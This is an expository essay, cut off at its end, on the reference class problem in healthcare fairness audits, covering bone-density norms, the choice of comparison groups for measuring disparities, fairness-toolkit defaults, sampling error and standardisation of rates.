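# The reference class problem in fairness evaluation: choosing the population against which a healthcare model is judged

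## What is a reference population, and why does a fairness test need one?

A reference population is a set of people against whom someone judges a patient, a group of patients or a medical model. A growth chart, for example, compares a child's height with the heights of other children of the same age. An auditor testing a diagnostic model for fairness compares its error rates between groups of patients, because the error rate in one group is not enough to show whether the model serves that group worse. Usually several populations could be used, they lead to different verdicts, and the measurements alone do not determine which one to choose. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It arises in healthcare whenever a model estimates a patient's risk or flags a measurement as abnormal, and whenever someone asks whether the model serves one group worse than another.

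Doctors diagnose osteoporosis, the loss of bone that makes fractures more likely, by comparing a patient's bone mineral density with the average for young women. The T-score is the number of standard deviations between the two, where a standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average. A 90-year-old woman might have a density of 0.55 grams per square centimetre at the femoral neck, the narrow part of the thigh bone just below the hip joint. The American survey norm in *Sex-specific association between lumbar spine-total hip T-score discordance and all-cause mortality* has a mean of 0.858 and a standard deviation of 0.120, so her T-score is (0.55 − 0.858) / 0.120, or about −2.6. This is below the World Health Organization's threshold of −2.5, so she has osteoporosis. If women of her own age average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.11 (invented figures, for illustration),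 her score against them is about −0.5, and roughly a third of them have thinner bones than she does.

Whether a 90-year-old woman is treated fairly depends on whom she is compared with. FRAX, a risk model that a British team developed in the late 2000s, estimates a patient's ten-year probability of fracture from age, sex, body mass index, previous fractures, smoking and several other factors. Suppose it estimates her risk at 25%. Binney (2022), in *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture*, describes two rules for turning that number into a decision. The National Osteoporosis Foundation in the United States recommends treatment at 20% whatever the patient's age, so she qualifies. Britain's National Osteoporosis Guideline Group used to set its threshold at the risk for a woman of the same age who had already broken a bone, which was 7% at age 50 and 34% at age 90. Under that rule she did not qualify,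 while a woman of 50 with a 10% risk did. She looks badly treated compared with the younger woman, but not compared with other women of 90, who all faced the same threshold. The British group has since capped its threshold at 20% from the age of 70.

### One case, many classes

The problem is much older than risk models. In 1876 the English logician John Venn observed that anything has indefinitely many properties and therefore belongs to indefinitely many classes. He asked how likely one John Smith, an Englishman of fifty with consumption (tuberculosis), was to reach sixty-one. Smith belongs both to the class of Englishmen of fifty and to the class of consumptives, which have different survival rates. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, gave the problem its name.

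Roth and Tolbert (2025) state the reference class problem formally in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*. A person *e* belongs to two classes, S₁ and S₂, neither of which contains the other, and the outcome F has a different frequency in each (Pr(F | S₁) ≠ Pr(F | S₂)). Anyone with enough data can measure frequencies in large classes, but nobody can measure Pr(F | *e*), the probability for this one person, because this person's next twelve months will happen only once.

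The philosopher Bolinger gives the example of a rodeo attended by 1,000 people, only 10 of whom paid for admission. The crowd includes 10 former Boy Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is a Canadian former Boy Scout. The probability that he got in without paying is 99% if the reference population is the whole crowd, 10% if it is the former Scouts and 33% if it is the Canadians.

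Using the narrowest class, the people who resemble Alfred in every known respect, doesn't solve the problem, because he is the only Canadian former Scout present and his behaviour is unknown. Reichenbach advised taking the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This doesn't settle Alfred's case either, because former Scouts and Canadians are both fairly narrow classes and neither contains the other.

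A hospital also runs out of data quickly as it divides patients into narrower classes. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 classes, and twenty produce more than a million. Suppose that 20% of a hospital's patients return within twelve weeks of discharge. With 10,000 past patients, the standard error of that estimate (its typical sampling error) is 0.4 percentage points. With 100 patients who closely resemble the one in question, it is 4 points, and with 10 it is about 13 points, which makes the estimate of very little use to the doctor. Adding a characteristic makes the class more like the patient but makes the estimated frequency less reliable. Choosing which characteristics to add first and when to stop requires judgement.

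Trying to keep only the characteristics that matter would lead the doctor into circular reasoning, as Hájek (2023) points out in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*. The right class for estimating how long someone will live would take in all the relevant evidence, but it is unclear what counts as relevant without appeal to probabilities, which the class was supposed to supply.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects other theories of probability as well as frequentism, which defines a probability as a frequency in some class. The classical theory counts equally possible cases, and the count depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Logical theories measure how far evidence supports a conclusion, so the answer varies with the evidence admitted. If probability is a physical tendency of some set-up, it varies with how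 the set-up is described. Subjectivists treat probability as a degree of belief, and those who want belief to follow known frequencies still have to choose which frequencies. A subjectivist can avoid the problem by allowing any internally consistent set of beliefs, but Hájek objects that such a theory no longer explains why probability should guide decisions.

Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional, meaning that it is always a probability *given* something. John Smith then has one chance of survival given that he is an Englishman of fifty and another given that he is consumptive, but no single chance that holds regardless of class. Hájek concedes that Smith's doctor still has the practical problem of choosing which probability to act on. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) similarly argues, in reply to the philosopher Fuller, that relabelling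 a patient's probability as a degree of belief does not help, because the hard part is deciding which objective facts should constrain that belief.

### Three jobs for a reference population

Healthcare uses reference populations for three purposes, and the literature often uses the same name for all three. A *reference class* is a set of similar cases in which the frequency of an outcome is used as an individual's probability of that outcome. A *norm population* is the people whose measurements define what counts as normal for others. A *comparison group* is the stated group, average or target that an auditor compares with one group's result, and the difference between the two is the disparity.

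With a reference class, a norm or a comparison group, someone selects a population, computes a summary of it and compares the case with that summary. Changing the population can therefore change the verdict even if the patient and the model stay the same. The three differ in how a choice of population can be shown to be bad. Doctors can check a reference class against later events, at least for groups of patients. A norm describes its own population correctly almost by construction, so people argue over whether that population suits the purpose. The choice of a comparison group depends on what the auditor thinks the patients are owed, which no measurement can settle. The problem Venn and Reichenbach described is only that of choosing a reference class for an individual's risk. Applying the name to the other two choices extends it to similar problems.

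Machine learning does not remove the reference class problem for individual patients. Roth and Tolbert describe training a model as ultimately an automatic way of finding groups of similar cases. A readmission model gives each patient one number, although other groupings might have justified a different one. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) describes an example from Kent and Shah. Guidelines agree that aspirin helps people at high risk of coronary heart disease and does not help those at low risk. Three validated scores estimate that risk from similar factors, but their developers used different datasets. Kent and Shah applied all three to a nationally representative population. For at least 60% of the patients who might receive aspirin, the recommendation depended on which score the doctor used, and the scores agreed more often for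 men than for women. The formulas also differ, so the choice of population may not explain all of the disagreement.

### Measuring a patient against a norm

Norm populations come with their own vocabulary. A *percentile* gives a patient's rank: someone at the 5th percentile has a lower value than about 95% of the norm population. A *z-score*, or deviation score, is the number of standard deviations between a measurement and the value that the norm population predicts for such a patient:

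z = (measured value − predicted value) / standard deviation

The *lower limit of normal* is the 5th percentile of the norm population, so one person in twenty in that population falls below it. When values follow a bell curve, it corresponds to a z-score of about −1.645. The T-score is an unusual z-score because its predicted value always comes from young women, whoever the patient is. Its cut-off of −2.5 is much stricter than the lower limit of normal, and only about 0.6% of those young women would fall below it.

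Doctors had reasons for choosing this odd norm. Bone thins with age in nearly everyone and fractures become more common, so if 90-year-olds were the norm, many people whose bones are likely to break would be classed as healthy. Binney shows that similar reasoning led the World Health Organization to judge older men against young women too. Men and women with the same measured density have about the same risk of fracture, but young men have denser bones on average. A male norm would therefore give a man a worse score than a woman with the same density and about the same risk. The cut-off was also a practical compromise. It placed about 30% of postmenopausal women in the osteoporosis category, which roughly matched their lifetime risk of fracture.

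The choice of norm also depends on the purpose. The International Society for Clinical Densitometry (ISCD), a professional body for bone measurement, recommends young white women as the norm for T-scores in patients of every ethnic group. But for women before menopause and men under 50, ISCD prefers a different score in its *Official Positions*, which it calls the Z-score. This score compares patients with people of the same age and, where adequate data exist, the same self-reported ethnicity. A Z-score of −2.0 or lower is "below the expected range for age", and bone density alone cannot establish osteoporosis in a man under 50.

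Even when two norms are both based on young women, they can give very different rates of disease. *Age-Dependence of Femoral Strength in White Women and Men* compares three norms in the same 44 women over 80. The norm supplied for Lunar scanners classified 27.3% of them as having osteoporosis, the norm for Hologic scanners 31.8%, and a norm from a cohort in Rochester 70.5%. Most of the jump to 70.5% comes from a higher cut-off. On the Lunar scale, the manufacturer's norm has a mean of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.12, which puts the cut-off at 0.68. The Rochester norm has a slightly higher mean, 1.00, and a smaller standard deviation, 0.09, which raises the cut-off to 0.775. Forty-four women are too few to establish the true prevalence at that age, but the differences between the three rates are due only to the norm because the women are the same.

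Philosophers of medicine disagree about whether facts can determine the right norm. Christopher Boorse defined health as statistically normal functioning for a person's age, sex and species (and, in his early work, race), and he held that this definition involves no value judgements. Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, replied that the result depends on which groups one admits. Among uncommonly heavy drinkers, a damaged liver is normal, and excluding them as a norm population because their livers are diseased requires already knowing what disease is. *Health and Reference Classes* (2020) defends Boorse, arguing that the charge of circularity makes excessive methodological demands and that distinguishing health from pathology need not depend on personal or cultural values. The history of osteoporosis counts against Boorse's further claim that clinicians simply use the natural groups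 their patients belong to, since in osteoporosis they set aside age and sex to track fractures, but it does not refute the defence in principle. *Reference-Class Problems Are Real* (2024) adds a case from children's medicine, where physicians adjust the norms for bone density using what they already know about health and disease.

### What a fairness test compares

A test of fairness between groups usually begins with counts of correct and incorrect results. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with a condition whom the model flags. A *false positive* is a flagged patient who does not have the condition, and the false positive rate is the share of patients without the condition whom the model flags. The invented figures below describe a model that flags people at high risk of fracture.

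| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients who go on to have a fracture | 200 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged by the model | 160 | 80 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| False positives | 160 | 180 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Share of all patients flagged | 32% | 26% |
| Share of flagged patients who have a fracture | 50% | 31% |

Most statistical criteria of group fairness belong to one of three families. Equal selection rates require the model to flag the same share of each group, and this model fails because its rates are 32% and 26%. Equal error rates require the same sensitivity, the same false positive rate or both, and here it passes. Equal meaning of scores requires the outcome to be equally frequent in every group among patients with the same score or flag. The model fails this too, because a flagged woman has a 50% chance of fracture and a flagged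 man 31%. This last requirement usually takes the form of calibration within groups. Hu (2024) argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that it brings back the classical reference class problem, because every patient belongs to many groups at once.

Each of these criteria compares one group's figure with another's, so a fairness test needs a reference population. A sensitivity of 80% for women is equal or unequal only in comparison with another figure. The men in the table also have a sensitivity of 80%, so the disparity between the two groups is zero. Both groups fall ten percentage points short of a 90% target.

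## How does the comparison group change the size of a disparity?

Public-health statisticians in the United States had to choose comparison groups long before anyone audited a medical model for fairness. Keppel, Pamuk and Lynch (2005), in *Methodological Issues in Measuring Health Disparities*, define a disparity as a group's distance from a specified reference point, their term for the comparison group. A disparity in this sense need not be unjust or caused by membership in the group. Their work was meant to help the government measure health disparities, which the federal programme Healthy People 2010 had promised to eliminate.

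The main example is infant mortality in 2000, broken down by the mother's race and Hispanic origin. The rate for infants of non-Hispanic white mothers was 5.7 deaths per 1,000 live births. That was 0.8 higher than the rate for infants of Asian or Pacific Islander mothers, which was the lowest of any group, and 1.2 higher than the programme's target of 4.5. But it was 1.2 lower than the rate for the whole population and 1.9 lower than the simple average of the five groups' rates. The rate for infants of non-Hispanic Black mothers, 13.6, was higher than all four reference points, but the gap ranged from 6.0 to 9.1.

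### Six possible comparisons

The same thing happens with a medical model. In an invented example, a model detects a disease with a sensitivity of 90% in group A, 80% in group B and 95% in group C. Of the patients who have the disease, 80% belong to A, 15% to B and 5% to C. The table gives the difference in sensitivity between each group and six possible comparison groups, in percentage points, with a minus sign where the group does worse.

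| Comparison group | Its sensitivity | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 88.75% | +1.25 | −8.75 | +6.25 |
| Everyone outside the group | 83.75% for A, 90.3% for B, 88.4% for C | +6.25 | −10.3 | +6.6 |
| Largest group (A) | 90% | 0 | −10 | +5 |
| Best-off group (C) | 95% | −5 | −15 | 0 |
| Unweighted average of the three groups | 88.3% | +1.7 | −8.3 | +6.7 |
| External target | 85% | +5 | −5 | +10 |

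B does worse on every line, by 5 to 15 points. A is above average on some lines and 5 points short on another.

The main argument for using the largest group as the comparison is that its figure is usually the most reliable. But other groups often do better, as Keppel and colleagues note, so a minority could match the majority and still fall well short of what is achievable.

Comparing everyone with the best-off group avoids this problem because all the differences are then in the same direction. Healthy People 2010 chose this comparison to emphasise how much improvement was possible. The choice assumes that every group could reach the best group's result. A practical drawback is that the best-off group may be very small, and may differ from year to year or between hospitals.

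The figure for the whole population is more stable, and it is the same whether the auditor divides patients by sex, age or race, which makes those audits easier to compare. But it shifts with the mix of patients, even if nothing changes within any group. An unweighted average counts every group equally regardless of size, so one extreme group can change it a lot.

A target has no sampling error and changes only when someone revises it. But someone has to set it, and shortfalls from targets based on different criteria are hard to compare. A target is also the only comparison in the table that can show when a model serves everyone equally badly. If sensitivity in A and C fell to 80%, B's disparity would disappear in the first five rows and remain 5 points in the last.

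*Issues in Evaluating Measures of Health Disparity*, a guide to measuring disparities in cancer, describes another possible comparison group, which is everyone better off than the group being studied. In 1996–2000, Black Americans had the highest rates of both kidney cancer and myeloma, and Asian and Pacific Islander Americans had the lowest. White and Hispanic people had kidney cancer rates close to the Black rate but myeloma rates close to the lowest rate, so the gap between Black people and everyone else was much wider for myeloma. Comparing Black people only with the best-off group does not show this difference.

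In the same guide's figures for cervical cancer, the size of the disparity for Hispanic women depends on the comparison group. They had 16.8 new cases per 100,000, which was 1.75 times the rate in the whole population, 2.21 times the rate among non-Hispanic white women and 2.43 times the rate among American Indian and Alaska Native women, who had the lowest rate.

Pearcy and Keppel (2003), in *Measuring reduction in disparity among several rates*, observe that a comparison group at the edge of the range, such as the best group or an ambitious target, tends to make disparities look large, while one near the middle tends to make them look small. They calculated that in 1991 the tuberculosis rates of American racial and ethnic groups differed on average by 24.2 cases per 100,000 from the rate of the best-off group, non-Hispanic white people, but by only 10.8 from the mean of the groups. Dividing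 each average by its comparison rate (4.1 and 23.4) widened the gap between the two methods to 595% against 46%.

### Why a large majority looks typical

The first two lines of the table are related by a simple formula. Let *p* be a group's share of the patients, *g* its result, *o* the result for everyone else and *T* the result for the whole population. The total is the weighted average of the two parts:

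T = p·g + (1 − p)·o

Subtracting *g* from both sides gives:

T − g = (1 − p)·(o − g)

A group's gap to the total equals its gap to everyone else multiplied by one minus its share of the patients the measure counts. For sensitivity, these are the patients who have the disease, and for the false positive rate, they are the patients who do not. Group B's gap to the total is 0.85 × 10.3, or 8.75 points.

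Comparing a group with the total understates how much it differs from everyone else, and the effect is greater for larger groups because they make up more of the total. Group A is 6.25 points ahead of everyone else but only 1.25 points ahead of the total. Disadvantages shrink in the same way. If a model had a sensitivity of 70% in a group with 80% of the patients and 90% in everyone else, the majority would be only 4 points below the total. A group with 5% of the patients and the same 20-point deficit would be 19 points below it. An auditor who compares each group with the total will therefore nearly always find that the majority looks typical, however well or badly the model performs for it.

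In *Reconsidering the Reference Category*, Johfre and Freese (2021) derive the same relationship for social surveys. In their example, Americans rated their own social position on a scale from 1 to 10. White respondents placed themselves 0.10 points above the overall average and 0.28 points above the average for everyone else. The two gaps were closer together for Latino respondents, a much smaller group, who placed themselves 0.38 points below the overall average and 0.45 points below the average for everyone else.

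Group sizes can even reverse a comparison between two places. Keppel and colleagues compared the percentage of mothers in Maine and Mississippi who had no prenatal care in the first three months of pregnancy in 1997–99. Non-Hispanic white women had the best rate in both states, 10.5% in Maine and 10.6% in Mississippi. The racial and ethnic groups differed from that best rate by an average of 8.0 percentage points in Maine and 10.8 in Mississippi, so Mississippi looked less equal. Measured from each state's total rate, the average difference was 7.7 points in Maine and 5.7 in Mississippi, so Maine looked less equal.

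White women had 95% of the births in Maine, so the state's overall rate was close to theirs and far from everyone else's. In Mississippi, White women had 53% of births and Black women had 43%, and the overall rate of 19.3% was between the two groups' rates.

When the statisticians also weighted each group's distance from the total by its share of births, Mississippi again had the larger disparity, with an average distance of 9.0 points compared with 0.9 in Maine. This weighted average describes the burden on a state's population fairly well, but it obscures the very high rate among American Indian mothers in Maine, who had fewer than 1% of the births.

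Neither method of weighting is neutral. *Issues in Evaluating Measures of Health Disparity* points out that if every American state gets equal weight, a man in California counts about a seventieth as much as a man in Wyoming. Weighting by population counts each person equally, but a small group's poor results then barely affect the summary. The Wisconsin health report card described in *Discounting Health Grades for Disparity* weights by population. It squares each group's distance from the population average, multiplies by the group's share of the population and adds up the results. For the sensitivities of the three groups in the table, the square root of that sum is 3.8 points, while the unweighted standard deviation is 7.6 points.

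### Differences, ratios and missed cases

An auditor also has to decide whether to subtract the two figures, which gives an absolute disparity, or divide one by the other, which gives a relative disparity. The absolute disparity is the same size whether the auditor counts detected or missed cases. The model detects 80% of cases in B and 95% in C, so it misses 20% and 5%, and the gap is 15 points either way. The relative disparity depends on which is counted. The model detects cases in B 84% as often as in C, which sounds like a modest shortfall, but it misses them four times as often. The ratios differ because one compares the 15 points with C's detection rate of 95% and the other with its miss rate of 5%.

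Whether a disparity appears to shrink or grow over time can depend on whether one counts the people who received care or those who did not. Between 1990 and 1998, the share of women over 40 who had recently had a mammogram rose from 52.7% to 68.0% among non-Hispanic white women and from 45.2% to 60.2% among Hispanic women. The absolute gap rose only slightly, from 7.5 to 7.8 percentage points. Keppel and colleagues show that the relative gap shrank from 16.6% to 13.0% when calculated from the women who had a recent mammogram, but grew from 13.7% to 19.6% when calculated from those who did not.

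Absolute and relative gaps can also move in opposite directions. Between 1990 and 2000, the gap in infant mortality between Black mothers and Asian or Pacific Islander mothers fell from 10.3 to 8.7 deaths per 1,000 births. As a percentage of the Asian or Pacific Islander rate, the gap rose from 156% to 178%, because that rate fell proportionally faster. *Measuring health disparities* (Moonesinghe and Beckles, 2015) explains that this can happen whenever a condition becomes more or less common in both groups. It can also happen when a medical model is updated, since a new version usually misses fewer cases in every group. If the model's next version missed 12% of cases in B and 2% in C, the gap would fall from 15 percentage points to 10, while the ratio would rise from four to six.

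Keppel and colleagues recommend reporting both absolute and relative disparities, and using adverse events when comparing relative disparities across health measures. For a diagnostic model, that means reporting missed cases as well as sensitivity. The advice is sensible, but someone still has to decide which figure to rely on when the two lead to different conclusions.

The *four-fifths rule*, a popular rule for fairness audits, comes from American employment law. Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a group's selection rate generally counted as evidence of adverse impact if it was less than 80% of the highest group's rate. Comparing against the highest rate is easy to understand in hiring, because being selected is the benefit and the highest rate is what the employer's procedure gave to some group of applicants.

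In medicine, the highest rate is not always the best one. A flagged patient may get early treatment or an unnecessary biopsy, so the group with the highest false positive rate is the worst off. The 80% threshold is also lenient when rates are high. If group C's sensitivity is 95%, the lowest sensitivity that would pass is 76%, and patients in a group at that level would be nearly five times as likely to be missed. The threshold is strict when rates are low. A model that flags 3% of one group and 5% of another would fail, although the difference is only two percentage points.

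Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit for measuring fairness, can compute the ratio, but its *Common fairness metrics* warns against relying on the threshold, describing the rule as "often misapplied" and not valid outside American federal employment law. Even there, a violation is only initial evidence of illegal discrimination. Satisfying the rule is equally weak evidence that a diagnostic model is fair, and the rates of missed cases in groups B and C show why.

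### When the best group is partly a lucky one

Choosing the best-off group from the data as the comparison group tends to exaggerate disparities, because measured sensitivities include sampling error. Suppose three groups each contain 50 patients with the disease, and the model's true sensitivity is 90% in all of them. Each measured figure has a standard error of about 4.2 percentage points. The highest figure will usually be above 90% by chance, and the lowest will usually be below it. On average, the measured gap between them will be about 7 points, although the true gap is zero. With ten such groups, it will be about 13 points.

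If the auditor names the comparison group before looking at the results, the errors still make each gap uncertain, but they are as likely to shrink it as to enlarge it.

In the earlier example, one patient in a small group can change the disparity. If the study included 400 patients with the disease, with 320 in A, 60 in B and 20 in C, the model would have found 19 of the 20 in C. Had it missed one more, C's sensitivity would have been 90%, and B's shortfall from the best-off group would have been 10 points instead of 15, even though B's results were the same. The comparison of B with C gives the largest disparity but is also the least precise, with a standard error of 7.1 points, against 5.4 for the comparison of B with A.

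Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six measures of how much a model's performance varies across groups, including the difference between the highest and lowest results, their ratio, and the average distance from the mean. They split 5,000 simulated people evenly into 5 to 150 groups, assigned each group a true performance, and compared the measured disparity with the true one. All six measures overstated the disparity, and the overstatement grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous. An auditor could therefore conclude that a model is less fair across 40 language groups than across 15 age groups, even if its true performance varies equally across both.

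Their remedy applies to one summary, the variance between groups. On average, the measured variance equals the true variance plus the average of the groups' squared standard errors. An auditor can estimate the second part and subtract it:

corrected variance = measured variance − average squared standard error

With 400 patients in the example above, the measured standard deviation across A, B and C is 7.6 points, and the corrected standard deviation is about 6.4.

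Calculating a margin of error for this figure requires a second correction, because the usual method, the bootstrap, adds another layer of sampling error by repeatedly drawing samples from the data and recalculating the result. Lum and colleagues tested the methods on 100 simulated groups with identical true performance. With no correction or only the first, intervals meant to contain the true variance 95% of the time never contained it in 1,000 trials. With both corrections, they contained it more than 99% of the time.

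They then trained a model on records of 48,842 people from the 1994 American census to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Some groups were tiny, and the oldest age group made up 0.1% of the test data. The model's sensitivity clearly differed across racial groups and across age groups without the corrections, but the data were compatible with no difference once the corrections were applied.

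That result does not show that the model treated the groups equally. When a group is small, the data can be consistent with no difference even if the group is at a serious disadvantage, and a hospital that waits for certainty may wait for years. Lum and colleagues advise against dropping small groups from the audit, since this can exclude people who are already marginalised. Their correction also does not apply to the gap between the best and worst groups, which many auditors report. Auditors can instead use half of the data to identify the best-off group and the other half to measure the distance from it. This removes the effect of choosing a group that did best by chance, but leaves fewer patients in each half.

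### What software and convention choose

Many auditors use a toolkit, which may supply the comparison group for them. Three widely used toolkits take quite different approaches, according to their documentation. By default, Fairlearn subtracts the lowest group's result from the highest group's, but users can choose to measure each group's difference from the whole population instead. AIF360 requires users to name a "privileged" and an "unprivileged" group for most of its measures, and subtracts the privileged group's result from the unprivileged group's. Aequitas divides each group's result by that of the largest group, the group with the lowest value, or a group the user names.

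| Toolkit | Comparison group | Result for sensitivity in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Highest group against lowest (default) | 15 points |
| Fairlearn | Whole population (option) | 8.75 points, the largest distance |
| AIF360 | A as privileged, B as unprivileged | −10 points |
| AIF360 | A as privileged, B and C together as unprivileged | −6.25 points |
| Aequitas | Largest group | B at 0.89 times A |
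| Aequitas | Group with the lowest value | B at 1.00, A at 1.13, C at 1.19 |

Two hospitals could run the same model on the same patients, follow their own software's instructions correctly, and report disparities of 15 points and 6.25 points. AIF360 at least makes the user think about the choice, but the user must know in advance which group is privileged. In the example, the model works best for C, although the large majority, A, is the obvious choice. Merging B with C also lets C's good results offset B's poor ones. AIF360 offers a few summary measures that cover all groups at once and don't need a privileged group.

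The Aequitas option that uses the group with the lowest value as the reference needs care, because a low value is good on some metrics and bad on others. For missed cases, the best-served group has the lowest value, so B scores 4.0 and the problem is obvious. But B, the worst-served group, has the lowest sensitivity, so on that metric it becomes the reference with a score of 1, and the other two groups are shown as deviating from it.

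Convention also influences the choice. In the example code that accompanies Aequitas, the comparison groups are Caucasian, male and aged 25 to 45. Social scientists tend to choose similarly. Johfre and Freese searched several years of two leading journals and examined every table that used race or gender to predict an outcome. White people were in the comparison group in 92% of the 132 tables on race, and men were the comparison group in 76% of the 230 tables on gender. Half of the race tables and 79% of the gender tables did not state the comparison group.

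In the regression models behind most of these tables, the choice does not alter the estimates, and a reader can work out the difference between any two groups by subtraction. Johfre and Freese object to the convention because it encourages readers to see the dominant group as normal and everyone else as a deviation. Their evidence is indirect. They cite an experiment in which the sentence "girls are as good as boys at math" strengthened the stereotype it was supposed to counter. They also have a practical objection, which is easier to verify. A typical table gives the margin of error only for comparisons with the chosen group, so if white patients are that group, a reader cannot tell from the table whether a difference between Black and Hispanic patients might be due to chance.

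Johfre and Freese propose five tests for choosing the comparison group, to be tried in order. Researchers should first look for a group that theory makes the natural baseline, such as the untreated patients in an experiment. If there isn't one, they should use the category from which the others develop, such as "married" when the other categories are "divorced" and "widowed". The third choice is the lowest category of a quantity such as income, and the fourth is a category defined by absence, such as "not employed". If none of these applies, as is usual with race and sex, they should pick the group that makes the other groups' figures positive.

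For sensitivity, this last test selects the worst-served group, B, as the reference, so A is 10 points higher and C is 15 points higher. When comparing two groups, Keppel and colleagues instead recommend measuring from the more favourable rate. Johfre and Freese want tables that are easy to read, while Keppel and colleagues want to measure consistently how far a group has to catch up.

The choice of comparison is partly an ethical one, but an auditor can let readers make a different choice by reporting how many of the patients with the disease the model detected in each group (288 of 320, 48 of 60 and 19 of 20). Readers can then calculate the disparity between B and any of the six comparison groups, as a difference or a ratio, with a margin of error. They can't do this from a single figure such as "a disparity of 15 points". The groups may also differ in age or in how advanced their disease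 is. The counts are not adjusted for such differences, and whether to adjust for them is a separate question.

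## Which patients should be counted, and which differences adjusted for?

A model may miss more cases in one group because it works less well for those patients, or because their disease is harder to detect. Advanced cancer is usually easier to see on a scan than early cancer, so a model may have high sensitivity in a group just because its patients reach hospital late. After choosing the groups and the comparison, an auditor still has to decide which patients to include and which differences between them to adjust for.

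Standardisation means recomputing each group's results as if all the groups had the same mix of patients. In the invented example below, a model detects a disease that can be mild or severe.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for mild disease | 70% | 65% |
| Sensitivity for severe disease | 95% | 75% |
| Share of cases that are mild | 80% | 30% |
| Overall sensitivity | 75% | 72% |

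The overall gap is 3 points, smaller than the gap for either mild disease (5 points) or severe disease (20 points). Most of B's patients have severe disease, which the model detects more easily in both groups, and this raises B's overall figure.

If B's patients had mild disease as often as A's do, the model's sensitivity in B would be 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 75%, or 67%, which is 8 points below its sensitivity in A. If A had B's mix of stages instead, sensitivity in A would be 87.5%, which is 15.5 points above B's. The 15.5-point gap measures how much worse the model works for B's actual patients. The model misses 280 of every 1,000 patients in B with the disease, but would miss 125 if it worked as well for them as it does for A's patients at the same stage.

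### Splitting the gap in two

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method in 1955 for dividing a raw gap like this into two parts, and the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a regression version in 1973 to study differences in wages. One part comes from different results for similar patients, and the other from different mixes of patients. If *m* is the share of a group's cases at each level of severity and *s* is the sensitivity at that level, the raw gap is:

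Σ m_A (s_A − s_B) + Σ (m_A − m_B) s_B = 8 − 5 = 3 points

It is also:

Σ m_B (s_A − s_B) + Σ (m_A − m_B) s_A = 15.5 − 12.5 = 3 points

Both equations are exact, and the data give no basis for choosing between them. Economists call this the index number problem. When they measure inflation between two years, the result depends on whether they price the goods people bought in the earlier year or the later one.

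Kitagawa compromised by averaging the two groups' mixes. In the example, 55% of cases would then be mild, the gap for similar patients would be 11.75 points, and the effect of the mix would be −8.75 points. But neither group has that mix. Pooling all the patients gives the mix of a real population, but that mix depends on the relative sizes of the groups. If A had four times as many cases as B, 70% of the pooled cases would be mild and the gap for similar patients would be 9.5 points.

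The choice of severity mix matters only because the gap varies with severity. Here it varies so much that the two separate gaps of 5 and 20 points are more useful than any single figure. The developer can also see from them that the place to start is severe disease in group B.

### How a new standard changed American inequalities

Statisticians usually standardise death rates by age, applying each group's rate at each age to the age distribution of a *standard population*. American health agencies used the population of 1940 for decades, then switched to that of 2000, which was considerably older. Krieger and Williams (2001), in *Changing to the 2000 Standard Million*, recalculated several measures of health with the 1940, 1970 and 2000 standards. Switching from the 1940 standard to the 2000 one markedly reduced the relative risk of fair or poor self-reported health among poor Americans compared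 with those on high incomes, even though the underlying health data were the same.

The choice of standard also affected comparisons by race. With the 1940 standard, the death rate of Black Americans was 1.6 times that of white Americans in both 1950 and 1995. With the 2000 standard, the ratio for 1995 was 1.4, according to Thurber, Thandrayen and colleagues (2021), in *Reflection on modern methods*. Anyone who compared the old figure for 1950 with the new one for 1995 would have seen apparent progress that came entirely from the change of standard.

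Thurber and colleagues give an example from five Australian states and territories in 2016. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people had a higher death rate than other Australians in every age group, but a lower overall death rate because they were much younger on average. The table shows deaths per 100,000 people.

| Standard population | Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander | Non-Indigenous | Difference | Ratio |
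|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 414 | 665 | about −250 | 0.62 |
| Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander population | 418 | 204 | 214 | 2.05 |
| Whole Australian population | 908 | 565 | 343 | 1.61 |

The national standard produces the larger difference and the smaller ratio because it gives more weight to old people, among whom death rates are high in both populations and the ratio between them is low. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people died at 3.65 times the rate of other Australians at ages 35 to 44, and at 1.12 times the rate at ages 75 and over.

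Thurber and colleagues recommend reporting the rate for each age group and, if a single figure is needed, using a standard that resembles the population under study. The rate of 908 is more than double the rate at which Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people actually died, and readers often mistake such figures for actual death rates. For the diagnostic model, this advice favours using B's own mix, which gives the gap of 15.5 points. The drawback is that results that use a different standard for each group are not comparable with one another, so an auditor who wants to rank ten groups needs one standard for all of them.

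### What is it fair to adjust for?

Adjusting for age is fairly uncontroversial, but adjusting for income or access to care is not. Suppose that in both group A and group B, a model detects 90% of cases among patients with complete medical records and 60% among patients with sparse ones. If 10% of A's patients and 50% of B's have sparse records, the model's sensitivity is 87% in A and 75% in B. Adjusting for the completeness of records reduces the gap from 12 points to zero. This calculation is correct and shows the developer that the problem lies in the records. But if B's records are sparse because B's patients cannot afford to see a doctor, an audit that reports only the adjusted figure will show no disparity, even though the model misses 12 more of every 100 cases in B than in A.

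American health researchers have argued for two decades about which differences to adjust for, largely over one definition. In 1999 Congress asked the Institute of Medicine to study racial and ethnic differences in care that access did not explain. Its 2003 report, *Unequal Treatment*, defines a disparity as a racial or ethnic difference in the quality of care that does not result from access, clinical need, patients' preferences or the appropriateness of the treatment. Under this definition, if fewer Black patients than white patients have a heart operation because fewer have insurance, the difference is not a disparity. The committee that wrote the report called separating access from quality an "artificial exercise", because insurance and education are closely tied to race in the United States. It also thought that barriers to access were probably the most serious obstacle to equitable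 care.

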